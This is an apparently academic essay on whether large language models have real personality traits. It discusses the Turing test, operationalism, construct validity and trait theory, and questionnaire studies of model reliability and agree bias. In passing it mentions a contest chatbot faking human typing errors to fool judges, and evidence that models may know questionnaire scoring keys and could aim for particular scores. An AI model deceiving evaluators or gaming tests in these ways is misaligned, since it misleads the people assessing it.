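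Defenders of the test reply that ELIZA's users weren't playing the imitation game. Turing's interrogator knows that one of the two players is a machine and is trying to find out which. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", and only the second resembles a serious test. The reply works well for Moor, who can ask for the most suspicious judges available, but less well for Proudfoot, whose account needs an average interrogator and excludes AI experts. Impressions of a chatbot's personality mostly come from friendly conversation, so ELIZA casts more doubt on them than on the Turing test.

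The test also favors machines that resemble humans. Turing asked whether a machine might think in a way "very different from what a man does" and so lose the game. He called this objection "very strong", but replied that it needn't trouble us if a machine does win. On this view, we can still infer that a machine thinks if it passes, but failing shows very little about whether it does.

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued this point in 1995. As Sugawara and Tsugita report, a winning program at the Loebner Prize, a regular Turing test contest, sometimes mistyped a word and then backspaced at human speed to correct it. Judges there also mistook a person for a machine because of their long, well-written paragraphs. Robert French argued that interrogators could unmask any machine that hadn't lived a human life by asking questions such as whether "Flugblogs" is a good name for a breakfast cereal.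 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people may not agree about such names, and that a machine might learn the same associations as a child does.

These complaints partly apply to personality tests. A model might be steady and considerate in ways that human questionnaires don't cover, just as a machine might think in ways that an interrogator would find strange. Turing suggested that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream would make it harder for people and the machine to be friendly in the way people are with one another.

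### Whether the objection contradicts Turing

Some researchers report that current language models pass the test. If a model does pass, then on the behaviourist reading it thinks. Anyone who says that it has no mind, and therefore no personality, contradicts that reading, and Bai and colleagues have a point here. But a thing can think without having stable traits, so a definition of intelligence doesn't settle whether it has them. We could extend behaviourism to traits and define being agreeable as being disposed to act considerately in many situations. A behaviourist would then have to take seriously the finding by Tosato and colleagues that answers shift with the order of the questions, because it would be evidence about whether the disposition exists.

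Moor's reading, that passing is evidence of a mind, is easier to reconcile with the objection, because a critic can accept it and still argue that other evidence outweighs a pass. The critic might use Shanahan and colleagues' view that a chatbot simulates characters, which offers another explanation of the same conversation. As for traits, evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Kind and unkind people can both convince a judge that they are human, so a model's doing so is almost no evidence of whether it is kind.

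On Proudfoot's reading, a model that appears intelligent to an average interrogator in the game is intelligent, which again counts against the claim that it has no mind. Proudfoot treats free will the same way, and the approach could easily be extended to agreeableness. A model would be agreeable if it appeared agreeable to normal observers under normal conditions, so it would be a contradiction to say that it met this standard but wasn't really agreeable.

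It is hard to decide which conditions are normal. A white wall looks red under a red lamp, and a model may sound warm because it was prompted to. To judge a lasting trait, observers would presumably have to see the model in many conversations, with no persona prompt. This view would also support ratings by observers, but it gives no particular reason to trust the model's ratings of itself.

None of the readings includes a claim about questionnaires, so Sühr and colleagues, who object that human personality tests don't fit language models, could accept any of them.

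### An interrogation and a questionnaire

An interrogator can follow up an answer, while a fixed questionnaire continues to the next statement. If a model marks "Make friends easily" as accurate, an interrogator could ask who its last new friend was, how they met and what they disagreed about, then return to the subject twenty minutes later to see whether the story had changed. Turing's viva relies on this freedom. The advantage of a fixed questionnaire is that everyone answers the same items, so researchers can compare the scores, whereas interrogators differ in skill and in what they think to ask.

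The results also mean different things. A judge in the imitation game decides which player is human, and a program can pass by posing as either a shy librarian or a loud salesman. A personality questionnaire is supposed to show how extraverted the program is in each case. Hayes and Ford complained that the Turing test can't measure anything, because it detects only complete success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests having judges give probabilities as a partial remedy, but a judge's 75 per cent confidence that A is the machine doesn't measure how outgoing A is.

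A questionnaire can be made into a Turing-style test. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions proposals that a machine should imitate human performance on psychometric tests. Judges could be shown two completed forms and asked which one a person had filled in. A model could pass with an extraversion score of 1.5 or 4.5, as long as its answers were consistent with one another in the way a person's are. A model that picked numbers at random might match the human average by chance and still be recognizable as a machine within a minute of conversation.

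The most important difference is that the imitation game rewards pretence. Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy would be to give the answers a man would naturally give, whatever its own might have been. This doesn't spoil the game as a test of intelligence. Block explains that a perfect actor could pretend to be in pain without feeling any, but pretending perfectly to be intelligent seems to require intelligence. The exception he found was an impossibly large machine.

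Kindness is more like pain in this respect. A con artist can be charming for five minutes, or for years if it is profitable, without caring about anyone. Performing a trait well shows that the performer understands the trait and can imitate it. That may be all a researcher needs from a simulated character, but it is poor evidence that the performer would behave the same way without being assigned the part.

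Someone could therefore consistently accept the Turing test and reject the questionnaires. They could agree with Moor that a long and hostile interrogation gives good evidence of thinking, and with Sühr and colleagues that nobody has shown that a human extraversion scale works for language models. An engineer might consistently do the reverse, regarding the Turing test as a contest in fooling people but using a questionnaire if its scores reliably predicted how patient a model would be with customers. Block denies that passing the Turing test is enough for intelligence, but he could still use a personality test to predict what the Aunt Bertha machine will type without contradicting his argument.

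Defenders of conversational tests and critics of questionnaires can ask for the same kind of evidence. Sugawara and Tsugita, who start from Turing, recommend that designers of language tests adopt the "validity argument" from psychological and educational testing, a series of checks on whether a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. Researchers who ask whether an agreeableness score means anything for a language model are asking for such checks, and they can do so without rejecting Turing's approach.

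Anyone who judges by behaviour has to accept evidence against a trait as well as evidence for it. In the viva, the examiner will fail a student who can't explain the sonnet. By the same standard, a model that keeps insulting the people it talks to is probably not considerate, whatever it wrote on the questionnaire. It would be inconsistent to accept pleasant conversations as scientific evidence but dismiss a critic's examples of unpleasant ones as metaphysics.

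A trait is a disposition, so people who could be considerate but seldom are don't count as considerate. A model that can sound considerate when prompted to has so far shown only the capacity. So it isn't enough to reply that the model was capable of being considerate but something got in the way. That defence is reasonable for intelligence, and Block moved from dispositions to capacities because someone who plays dumb is still intelligent.

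## Whether asking for a real trait is metaphysics or science

Bai and colleagues give no argument for their claim that disputes about "real personality" are metaphysics and not science. Some physicists and philosophers made a similar complaint in the 1920s and 1930s, when they tried to rid science of questions that no measurement could answer. Psychologists soon took up the idea. Most philosophers later abandoned it, and several of their reasons for doing so apply to personality scores.

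### Operationalism and verificationism

The American physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. The existing gauges broke down, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant at levels nobody could yet measure. He answered, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Laying a ruler along a table and timing a beam of light to the moon are different operations, so strictly speaking they define two concepts of length. Bridgman also thought that a question had no meaning if no operation could answer it.

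The logical positivists, philosophers active at the same time, held a similar view called verificationism, that the meaning of a statement lies in how one would check it. According to PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, operationalism concerns single words rather than whole sentences. On either view, two people who agree about everything a model does and would do have nothing left to disagree about when they ask whether it *really* has a personality.

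Psychologists adopted operationalism more eagerly than physicists did. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding, though he didn't deny that hunger is also a feeling. By the same method, a model's agreeableness would be its score on a particular agreeableness questionnaire. Bridgman thought behaviourists were wrong to use his idea to keep private experience out of science, and he later said he had "created a Frankenstein".

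One standard objection to operationalism is that if a test defines a trait, the test can't be wrong. A strict operationalist would have to accept that BART was moderately open, even though it apparently agreed with almost every statement. Each test would also define its own trait, so the long and short questionnaires that Serapio-García and colleagues used would measure two different extraversions, and deleting an item from either would produce another. Bridgman let scientists keep one name for two methods that gave the same numbers, but only for convenience. The philosopher Carl Hempel replied that operationalism would leave science with endless concepts and no simple account of nature.

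Science also needs concepts that nobody measures directly. Bridgman himself accepted the wavefunction of quantum mechanics, as long as the theory containing it was connected to measurement somewhere. A hidden trait could meet that condition if it led to predictions about behaviour.

Verificationism had problems. No finite number of observations can verify a law about all metals, and no observation could verify the verificationists' own principle. Dispositions were especially awkward, as Rudolf Carnap recognized in the 1930s. If "soluble" just means "if someone puts it in water, it dissolves", and we count that statement as true whenever nobody puts the thing in water, then a wooden match that burned up without ever getting wet was soluble. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that nobody had ever insulted would be patient with people who insult it. To avoid this, we have to talk about what *would*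 happen, which goes beyond any record of what did. Since traits are dispositions, a strict ban on going beyond the record would rule out human personality too.

Bai and colleagues themselves explain how a language model simulates people by supposing that its parameters contain a hidden "world model", a body of probabilities about people and events. They call this hypothesis "true only to a certain extent" and value it mainly as a framework for interpretation. But if it is scientifically acceptable to infer a hidden world model from what a language model writes, inferring a trait can't be unscientific merely because the trait is hidden.

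### What a test score refers to

A score of 4.5 for extraversion could be a convenient summary of someone's answers. It could also refer to a construct, which is an attribute researchers postulate because it helps them make predictions, or to an attribute that exists before the test and causes the answers. These accounts differ on whether people who use the score have to ask if the trait is real.

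The summary account is the most cautious. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* officially adopts it, using "personality" only for patterns of answers, but the study is more ambitious than that. It includes several questionnaires on depression and anxiety, partly to see whether models behave consistently across related tests, and one of its stated aims is to assess the risks of long-term personal conversations with AI. If a depression score only summarized one set of answers, there would be no particular reason to expect a second depression questionnaire to give a similar result, or to expect either to indicate anything about conversations.

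Summaries can still be useful. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), give the example of socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and neighbourhood. It may predict health well. But a raise in salary increases someone's socioeconomic status, and not the other way round. Psychologists usually assume, by contrast, that dominant people agree with "I try to control others" because they are dominant.

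Even in research on people, it isn't always clear whether a Big Five score is meant to summarize someone's answers or to explain them. Researchers often look for traits with principal component analysis, which calculates weighted sums of the answers, and a weighted sum of answers can't have caused them. Borsboom (2006) complains that serious statistical modelling of measurement is rare throughout psychology.

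Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed the account based on predictions for traits that psychologists had no agreed standard for measuring, such as proneness to anxiety. In their example, scores on a test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures ambition, the results should differ when the sweating is caused by a threat to the students' finances. Suppose the scores also correlate .45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, and hardly at all with the students' career aims. Anxiety then looks like a better explanation than ambition.

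Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations a "nomological network". When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong or the experiment may be flawed. A researcher can revise the theory, but then has to test the new version on fresh data. If the predictions keep failing, the researcher can't go on claiming that the test measures the construct. Cronbach and Meehl also warn people who do this kind of research against talking as if they were operationalists.

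If a test measures patience in chatbots, high scorers might be expected to explain something a fifth time without becoming curt. The same behavior would be expected if the test measured a tendency to give socially approved answers. The two hypotheses predict different behavior when a user says that they admire bluntness and then asks the same question again. A model that only seeks approval should become blunter, while a patient one might still take its time. This is an ordinary empirical test, although nobody can see the trait directly.

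In his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom attacks Cronbach and Meehl's account at length. He argues that psychological theories, which he calls "nomological sketchwork", are too vague for a network to pick out a single attribute. For example, many things besides intelligence go with more general knowledge and less crime. The account also seems to let a psychologist say that a test measures attitudes to nuclear power while denying that attitudes exist, and Borsboom doesn't see how both could be true.

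Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a causal account instead. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in temperature move the mercury. On this account, saying that a questionnaire measures a model's extraversion implies that the model's extraversion exists. Asking whether it exists is part of the science, because the measurement is valid only if it does.

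Borsboom admits that such claims are difficult to prove or refute, but he insists that usefulness is no substitute for them. He gives the example of a well-known intelligence test that comes in a big, heavy box. The box is very useful for hitting people on the head, but that doesn't make the test a valid measure of anything. Similarly, a score that predicts how a model treats customers may be useful whatever causes it, but that only justifies using the score for prediction, not calling it a measurement of agreeableness.

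On the causal account, an unreliable test can still be valid, because Borsboom separates whether a test measures the right attribute from how well it measures it. The shifting answers that Tosato and colleagues found could therefore come from a real trait and a lot of noise. They are a good reason not to rely on a score, but they don't show that there is no trait.

A good statistical fit does not show that a real trait exists. Borsboom and colleagues mention a demonstration in which a researcher treated people's coin tosses as answers to test items, and the data fitted a standard measurement model perfectly. They also report that the correlations behind the Big Five could equally well come from six distinct types of people. Jiang and colleagues reason that if a language model has a personality, its answers should be about as consistent as a person's. That is a fair prediction, but the answers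 could be consistent for other reasons, such as the language model having learned which statements usually go together. Better evidence would come from changing the suspected attribute inside the language model, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the scores changed with it.

Language models have one advantage over people as subjects, which is that a researcher can ask them the same question many times with no memory of earlier answers, by opening a new conversation each time. Suppose 70 per cent of people with a certain level of extraversion say that they make friends easily. Each of them might have a 70 per cent chance of saying so on any occasion, or 70 per cent of them might always say so and the rest never. To find out, psychologists would have to question the same person repeatedly and wipe their memory after each answer. One classic textbook does imagine brainwashing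 people between tests, but Borsboom and colleagues conclude that psychologists can't test which of the two is true. Miotto and colleagues did put the same questions to GPT-3 repeatedly. This method shows how much a single model's answers vary, but not why.

A causal account also has to locate the cause. Block's imaginary machine stores every sensible conversation his Aunt Bertha might have. If Bertha had been shy, the programmers would have stored shyer replies, so a questionnaire given to the machine arguably measures Bertha. A language model's scores may similarly reflect the people who wrote its training text, or the developers who chose its manner. An outside origin doesn't disqualify a trait, since people get theirs from genes and upbringing. But upbringing leaves a person with lasting features that affect many different actions, whereas Block's machine has only separate entries in a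 list. Researchers can investigate whether a language model works more like the person or the list.

Bai and colleagues can avoid most of this by adopting the summary account, since they only need to check whether simulated and real people's answers form similar patterns. On that account, they are right that nobody needs to settle whether the personality is real, but their scores describe only the answers.

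### The same dispute about people

Allport (1927), in *Concepts of Trait and Personality*, reports a proposal by the psychologist Percival Symonds that sounds much like Bai and colleagues' advice. Symonds wanted researchers to concentrate on reliability because "we are never sure of the existence of traits". Allport later became the best-known defender of the opposite view. Dewey (2007), in *Traits and Types*, explains that Allport considered traits as real as height, weight or eye colour. In one of Allport's examples, an American in the 1950s with an overriding fear of communism sees a communist sympathizer in every liberal, professor and peace campaigner. These people have little in common, so Allport explains the uniform reaction by something in the person who reacts.

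If he was right, people should behave fairly consistently across situations. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence and found much less consistency than trait theories suggested. Children who cheated on one task were often honest on another. Correlations between a trait questionnaire and behaviour, or between behaviour in two situations, seldom rose much above .30, a level that accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance.

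Defenders of traits replied that a single act is a poor measure of anyone. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at *r*, and we average over *n* occasions, the expected correlation between two such averages is

*n r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*)

With *r* = .30 and *n* = 10, this comes to .81. How much someone talks at one party is a poor guide to how much they will talk at the next, but their average over ten parties is a good guide to their average over another ten. The same arithmetic could apply to chatbots. One rude reply or one charming conversation wouldn't show whether a model has a considerate disposition.

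Other psychologists, known as interactionists, explain behaviour by the combination of person and situation. A child may regularly hit back when other children tease her and regularly obey when an adult warns her. Her aggression looks inconsistent overall, but her reaction to each situation is quite predictable. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to chatbots by varying the traits, the role and the manner of speaking that a prompt assigns. They describe their results as estimates of how the model comes across, not of its "true" personality. On an interactionist view, a model that is brisk when playing a salesperson and playful in casual chat may still have stable dispositions, each tied to a kind of situation. Random changes within the same situation would be much harder to reconcile with stable dispositions.

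In *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality* (1983), David Buss and Kenneth Craik gave up the idea that traits explain behaviour. On their view, calling Mary dominant means that over some period she has done many dominant things compared with other people, such as taking charge of meetings. An observer can count such acts, and a count of a chatbot's considerate replies would establish a trait of this kind without any claim about its mind. But the count wouldn't explain the replies or give much assurance that they will continue after an update. Some acts would also be hard to classify without knowing the motive. Laughing at the boss's jokes, for example, might be friendly or ambitious.

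*Global Traits* (1991) defends Allport's side, arguing that traits provide "legitimate, if necessarily incomplete, explanations of behavior". Its evidence includes correlations between personality and behaviour, and agreement between people who judge the same person. This is good evidence that people differ in lasting ways, but Buss and Craik could accept nearly all of it, because judges will also agree about someone who simply does many dominant things. A treatment that reduced a person's fear of communism and, with it, their suspicion of professors, liberals and peace campaigners would be stronger evidence for Allport's view.

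The dispute about human traits was partly about what the word "trait" should mean, but it also produced predictions and changed what counted as a fair test. Mischel's criticism gave researchers good reason to observe people on more occasions and in more situations, which calling the question metaphysical would not have done.

### Whether personality needs feeling

Some people who deny that language models have personality mean that the models feel nothing. Song and colleagues treat whether models have emotions, self-awareness and consciousness as a separate question, and study only whether they show consistent patterns of behaviour.

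The separation is easy for some traits. "Work hard", a conscientiousness item, could describe a system that checks its results thoroughly and feels nothing. "Worry about things", a neuroticism item, is less clear. "Worry" could mean a pattern of attention, in which someone keeps returning to what could go wrong, or the unpleasant feeling that usually comes with it. A model could have the pattern without the feeling. If neuroticism includes the feeling, then an unconscious model can't be neurotic, or calm in the way a person is, however it answers the test, though it could still be conscientious. A lack of consciousness would therefore count more heavily against some Big Five traits than others.

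Behaviour can establish the pattern but is poor evidence about the feeling. A model that has learned from millions of descriptions of worry would probably write convincingly about worry whether or not it felt any. People who think consciousness depends on a particular kind of internal organization can look for that organization in a model, but they would still have to persuade everyone else that their theory was correct.

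### Simulating a trait and having one

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) imagined someone locked in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and the person uses the rules to send back excellent answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulation of a rainstorm to make someone wet.

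Critics replied that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rule book and do all the work in their head, and would still not understand Chinese. The two sides still disagree, partly because they both accept the same description of what the room does.

Whether Searle's argument rules out a personality trait in a language model depends on the trait. Some simulations actually do what they simulate. A simulated calculator adds, and a chess program that simulates a cautious player makes cautious moves. If patience means continuing to give clear explanations to someone who is slow to understand, then a program that does this reliably is patient in that sense. If patience also means holding back irritation for another person's sake, the program needs irritation and concern, and Searle would say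 that following rules can't produce them. People who agree with Searle about understanding can therefore still attribute some traits to models.

Searle grants at the start of his argument that the machine's answers are perfect, so no answer a model gives on a questionnaire or in conversation could count against his view. He thought that brains produce minds through particular causal powers, so a discovery about those powers would bear on it.

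### Patterns, roles and beliefs

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) sets a weaker condition for being real. Its main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A certain group of five switched-on cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. The grid contains only cells, but someone who tracks gliders can predict it with far less work than someone who calculates every cell. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in much the same way. They are patterns in behaviour, and a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than a complete list of the data.

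The same idea applies to traits. Suppose we sort 1,000 of a chatbot's replies into patient and curt, and find about 500 of each. Listing the results one by one takes 1,000 bits. Suppose also that the rule "patient unless the user is rude" is right 950 times. Anyone who has the users' messages can then reconstruct the results from the rule and a list of the 50 exceptions, which takes fewer than 300 bits. This shorter description shows that there is a pattern. If no rule did better than a list, there would be no disposition of this sort to find. We would also have to test the rule on new replies, because it might fit these ones by luck.

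Dennett's standard is weaker than the causal account. He allows that two observers might see different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, with no further fact making one of them right. One might call the chatbot agreeable and another might say it follows instructions strictly. If both descriptions predicted its behaviour equally well, Dennett could accept both. Borsboom would want to know which attribute was causing the replies, and that might require looking inside the model.

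Role-play accounts attribute the pattern to a character, and Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying model has an authentic voice. Researchers can test that denial by checking whether the same wordy, conciliatory manner appears when the model plays a pirate, a judge or nobody in particular. If it does, it would be natural to attribute the manner to the model, as we attribute an accent to an actor who can't lose it. Someone could insist that this manner was another role, but if they would say that about any manner, no behaviour could count against their view, and the charge of metaphysics would be fair.

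Other philosophers ask whether models have states that work like beliefs. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like. The state should be accurate, cohere with the model's other belief-like states, work uniformly across subjects and guide what the model does. The last condition matters most for traits, because a model may contain detailed information about agreeable people, as a novelist does, without being agreeable itself. Simon Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models satisfy important conditions for having internal representations, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether they have robust dispositions to act, which a trait requires.

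### Which questions evidence can settle

The accounts' requirements differ so much that one model could have a personality on some accounts and lack one on others. The table lists what each account requires and what would count against a claim that the model has the trait. For role-play and Searle's view, which deny that the model has something, it lists what would count against the denial.

| View | What a model would need | What could count against the claim |
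|---|---|---|
| Score as definition (operationalism) | A score on the test | Nothing, because the test defines the trait |
| Summary of acts (Buss and Craik) | Many acts of the relevant kind over a period, compared with others | A count showing that such acts are rare |
| Construct in a network of predictions | Scores that fit a theory about other tests and behaviour | Repeated failure of the theory's predictions |
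| Existing cause of the scores | An attribute that makes the scores vary | Evidence that something else produces the variation, or that changing the attribute leaves the scores alone |
| Interactionism | Regular responses to particular kinds of situation | Unpredictable responses to the same kind of situation |
| Real pattern (Dennett) | A pattern that makes behaviour easier to predict | No rule that predicts new behaviour better than chance |
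| Role-play | For the character, a stable profile; the underlying model has no voice of its own | A distinctive manner that persists in every role |
| Simulation is not enough (Searle) | The causal powers that produce minds, beyond running a program | No behaviour; perhaps a discovery about how brains produce minds |
| Feeling is necessary | Conscious experience of the relevant kind | No behaviour by itself; perhaps internal evidence, given an accepted theory of consciousness |

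On every view from the summary of acts to role-play, evidence can count for or against a claim about a trait, although the causal account may need evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour. Tests of behaviour can't settle the last two views, and Bai and colleagues' charge of metaphysics fits them fairly well. Oddly, it fits strict operationalism too, because if a score can't be mistaken, evidence can't count against it, just as it can't count against a claim about hidden minds. Two people could agree on every transcript, score and prediction and still disagree about whether the model feels anything when it describes itself as anxious, but they couldn't reasonably keep disagreeing about whether it becomes curt when people insult it.

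## Evidence from questionnaires

If a language model's scores measure traits of the kind people have, answers about the same trait should correlate, different tests of that trait should agree, and the five traits should stay fairly distinct. Some studies have found most of these patterns and others hardly any. Much of the disagreement arises because some studies compared the many characters a single model can play, while others compared many models in their default state.

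### One model, many characters

Serapio-García and colleagues made the fullest case for the scores, first in a 2023 preprint and then in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They turned each model into 1,250 respondents by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale. Each respondent answered 419 items.

The version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gave nearly useless answers. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency, ran from −0.55 to 0.67. For Flan-PaLM, the same model after further training to follow instructions, reliability averaged in the middle to high 0.90s. The average correlation between matching scales on the long and short questionnaires was 0.05 for PaLM and 0.87 for Flan-PaLM. All six base models in the study, which lacked this further training, failed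 the comparison.

The models had more difficulty distinguishing between the traits. Only five of the twelve instruction-tuned models reached the required average gap of 0.40 between the correlations of matching and non-matching scales. GPT-4o's gap was 0.48. GPT-3.5 Turbo's was only 0.28, even though its matching scales correlated at 0.84.

The scores of the larger instruction-tuned models also fitted what psychologists know about people. Conscientious people tend to value achievement and conformity, and in the largest Flan-PaLM, conscientiousness correlated with measures of achievement (.74) and conformity (.73). Those measures were also questionnaires, so the correlations are between two sets of questionnaire answers.

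All of this is evidence about simulated personality, and a model could produce it just by understanding which statements describe the same sort of person. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. They found that scores were more reliable and valid in the models that did better at reading comprehension and reasoning, and they suspect that the same mechanisms are behind both.

A model may also have learned the tests from its training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) checked whether models had memorized the items and scoring rules of well-known questionnaires and could aim for a particular score. Most of the models showed such knowledge, and the questionnaires included the 44-item one that Serapio-García and colleagues used. A psychologist would be suspicious of very consistent answers from someone who had learned the scoring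 key. But the study leaves open whether models use the key when they answer.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

A model that understands the statements should at least not contradict itself. For *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Tom Sühr and three colleagues gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without assigning them a persona. They compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had filled it in online. The models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted".

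The researchers measured this tendency as an "agree bias":

agree bias = (mean score on forward-keyed items) − (mean score on reverse-keyed items after reversal)

The bias is close to 0 for a consistent respondent and 4 for someone who strongly agrees with everything. The human average was close to 0, while GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6 and the other two models had 1.5. About one person in nine has a bias as large as GPT-4's, so GPT-4 was unusual but still within the human range. Fewer than one person in 200 has a bias as large as that of the other two models.

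This is a problem for anyone quoting a single extraversion score, because the score would change if the questionnaire had more forward-keyed and fewer reverse-keyed items. But three models are too few to show whether other models have the same problem.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, took up that question with 56 models, of which 46 were open and 10 proprietary. They treated each model as one respondent in its default state, gave it the 300-item Big Five questionnaire one item at a time, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Their analysis assumes that each answer has a simple structure:

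*x* = *m* + *k*(θ − *m*) + *b* + ε

Here *x* is the answer, *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), and θ is the respondent's level of the trait, on the same scale. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias *b* is positive for someone inclined to agree with anything and negative for someone inclined to disagree, and ε is random noise.

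Over many items the noise roughly averages out. The mean raw answers, before any reversal, are then

forward mean = θ + *b*

reverse mean = 6 − θ + *b*

A higher level of the trait raises the first mean and lowers the second, whereas a stronger tendency to agree raises both. Half the difference between the means therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

θ = 3 + (forward mean − reverse mean) ÷ 2

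*b* = (forward mean + reverse mean) ÷ 2 − 3

In a test of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Suppose Anna averages 2.1 on the forward-keyed items and 4.1 on the reverse-keyed ones. Her trait level is 3 + (2.1 − 4.1) ÷ 2 = 2.0, so she is fairly calm. Her bias is (2.1 + 4.1) ÷ 2 − 3 = 0.1, which is almost none.

Now suppose a model averages 4.0 and 3.8. Its trait level is 3 + (4.0 − 3.8) ÷ 2 = 3.1, almost exactly in the middle, and its bias is (4.0 + 3.8) ÷ 2 − 3 = 0.9. On the forward-keyed items alone it would score 4.0 and look anxious. On the reverse-keyed items alone it would score 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 and look about as calm as Anna. A researcher could get either result by choosing the items. (The agree bias that Sühr's team measured is twice *b*, so GPT-4's 0.6 corresponds to a *b* of 0.3.)

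These formulas describe one respondent at a time. To find out why respondents differ from one another, Meyer and colleagues calculated the correlation ρ between the forward mean and the reverse mean across each group. If people differ mainly in how much they worry, those who agree more with "I worry about things" will agree less with "I keep my cool", and ρ will be negative. If they differ mainly in how readily they agree, ρ will be positive. Write V(θ) for the variance of the trait across respondents and V(*b*) for the variance of the bias. If the trait and the bias are independent and the noise is negligible,

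ρ = (V(*b*) − V(θ)) ÷ (V(*b*) + V(θ))

Adding 1 to both sides and dividing by 2 gives the share of the variation that comes from bias, which Meyer and colleagues call π:

π = V(*b*) ÷ (V(*b*) + V(θ)) = (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. The bias share was therefore (1 − 0.82) ÷ 2 = 0.09 for people and (1 + 0.68) ÷ 2 = 0.84 for models. Across all five traits, the bias share ranged from 9 to 16 per cent for people and from 81 to 90 per cent for models.

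Five of the models answered every item with the same number, which is pure bias. Without them, the correlations still ran from +0.55 to +0.74, so bias would account for roughly 78 to 87 per cent of the variation. Meyer and colleagues also considered whether models misread negated statements, and found that leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation made almost no difference.

### What the bias explains

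A response bias can make a poor test look reliable. If a scale has four forward-keyed items and the answers reflect nothing but bias, every pair of items correlates at +1 and the scale looks perfectly consistent. If two of the items are replaced with reverse-keyed ones, then once their scores are reversed, the two forward-keyed items still correlate at +1 with each other, as do the two reverse-keyed items, but the four mixed pairs correlate at −1. The average correlation over the six pairs is (2 − 4) ÷ 6, or about −0.33.

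Meyer and colleagues found nearly this pattern in 29 scales and tasks, most of them measures of risk-taking. Models answered very consistently when almost all the items pointed the same way, with alphas from 0.85 to 0.96, and very inconsistently when the two directions were balanced. The proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with the consistency of the answers at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. The correlation remained strong when the researchers changed the order of the answer options or let the model see earlier items.

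They want other researchers to re-examine published reliability figures, including those of Serapio-García and colleagues. But this bias can't easily explain the high alphas in that study. The 300-item questionnaire is close to balanced, so a bias that varied between respondents would tend to lower alpha. And if a model adds 0.9 to every answer whichever of the 1,250 characters it plays, the correlations between their answers don't change. The same model could therefore play its characters quite consistently and still have default scores that depend on how the items are keyed.

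The bias share of 84 per cent doesn't rule out that some models have a calm disposition, because it describes the differences between models, not the answers of any one of them. If developers had trained every model to be equally calm, the trait variance would be zero and the bias share 100 per cent, however calm the models were. That probably isn't what happened here, since the models' estimated trait levels were mostly near the midpoint and not at the calm end.

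More capable models had less bias. Among the open models, size made little difference, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The proprietary models had less bias than the open ones. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues tested them in April and May 2026, so newer models may well have less bias. Ten proprietary models are too few to establish that bias falls as capability rises.

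The cause of the bias is unclear. Sühr's team suggested that models learn to agree because human raters reward agreement during training, but that doesn't explain why some models in the larger sample leaned towards disagreeing with everything. As a remedy, Meyer and colleagues suggest printing the answer scale backwards for half the items, which nobody has tried. A preference for high numbers would then push scores on the two halves of the test in opposite directions, without requiring new statements.

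### Five traits or one

Reverse-keyed items deal with the tendency to agree, but they don't show whether a model's answers separate into the five human traits. Sühr's team tested this in a second experiment with the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire. Without a persona, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, even at temperature 1, and answers that don't vary can't be correlated. The team therefore had each model answer as 100 different characters.

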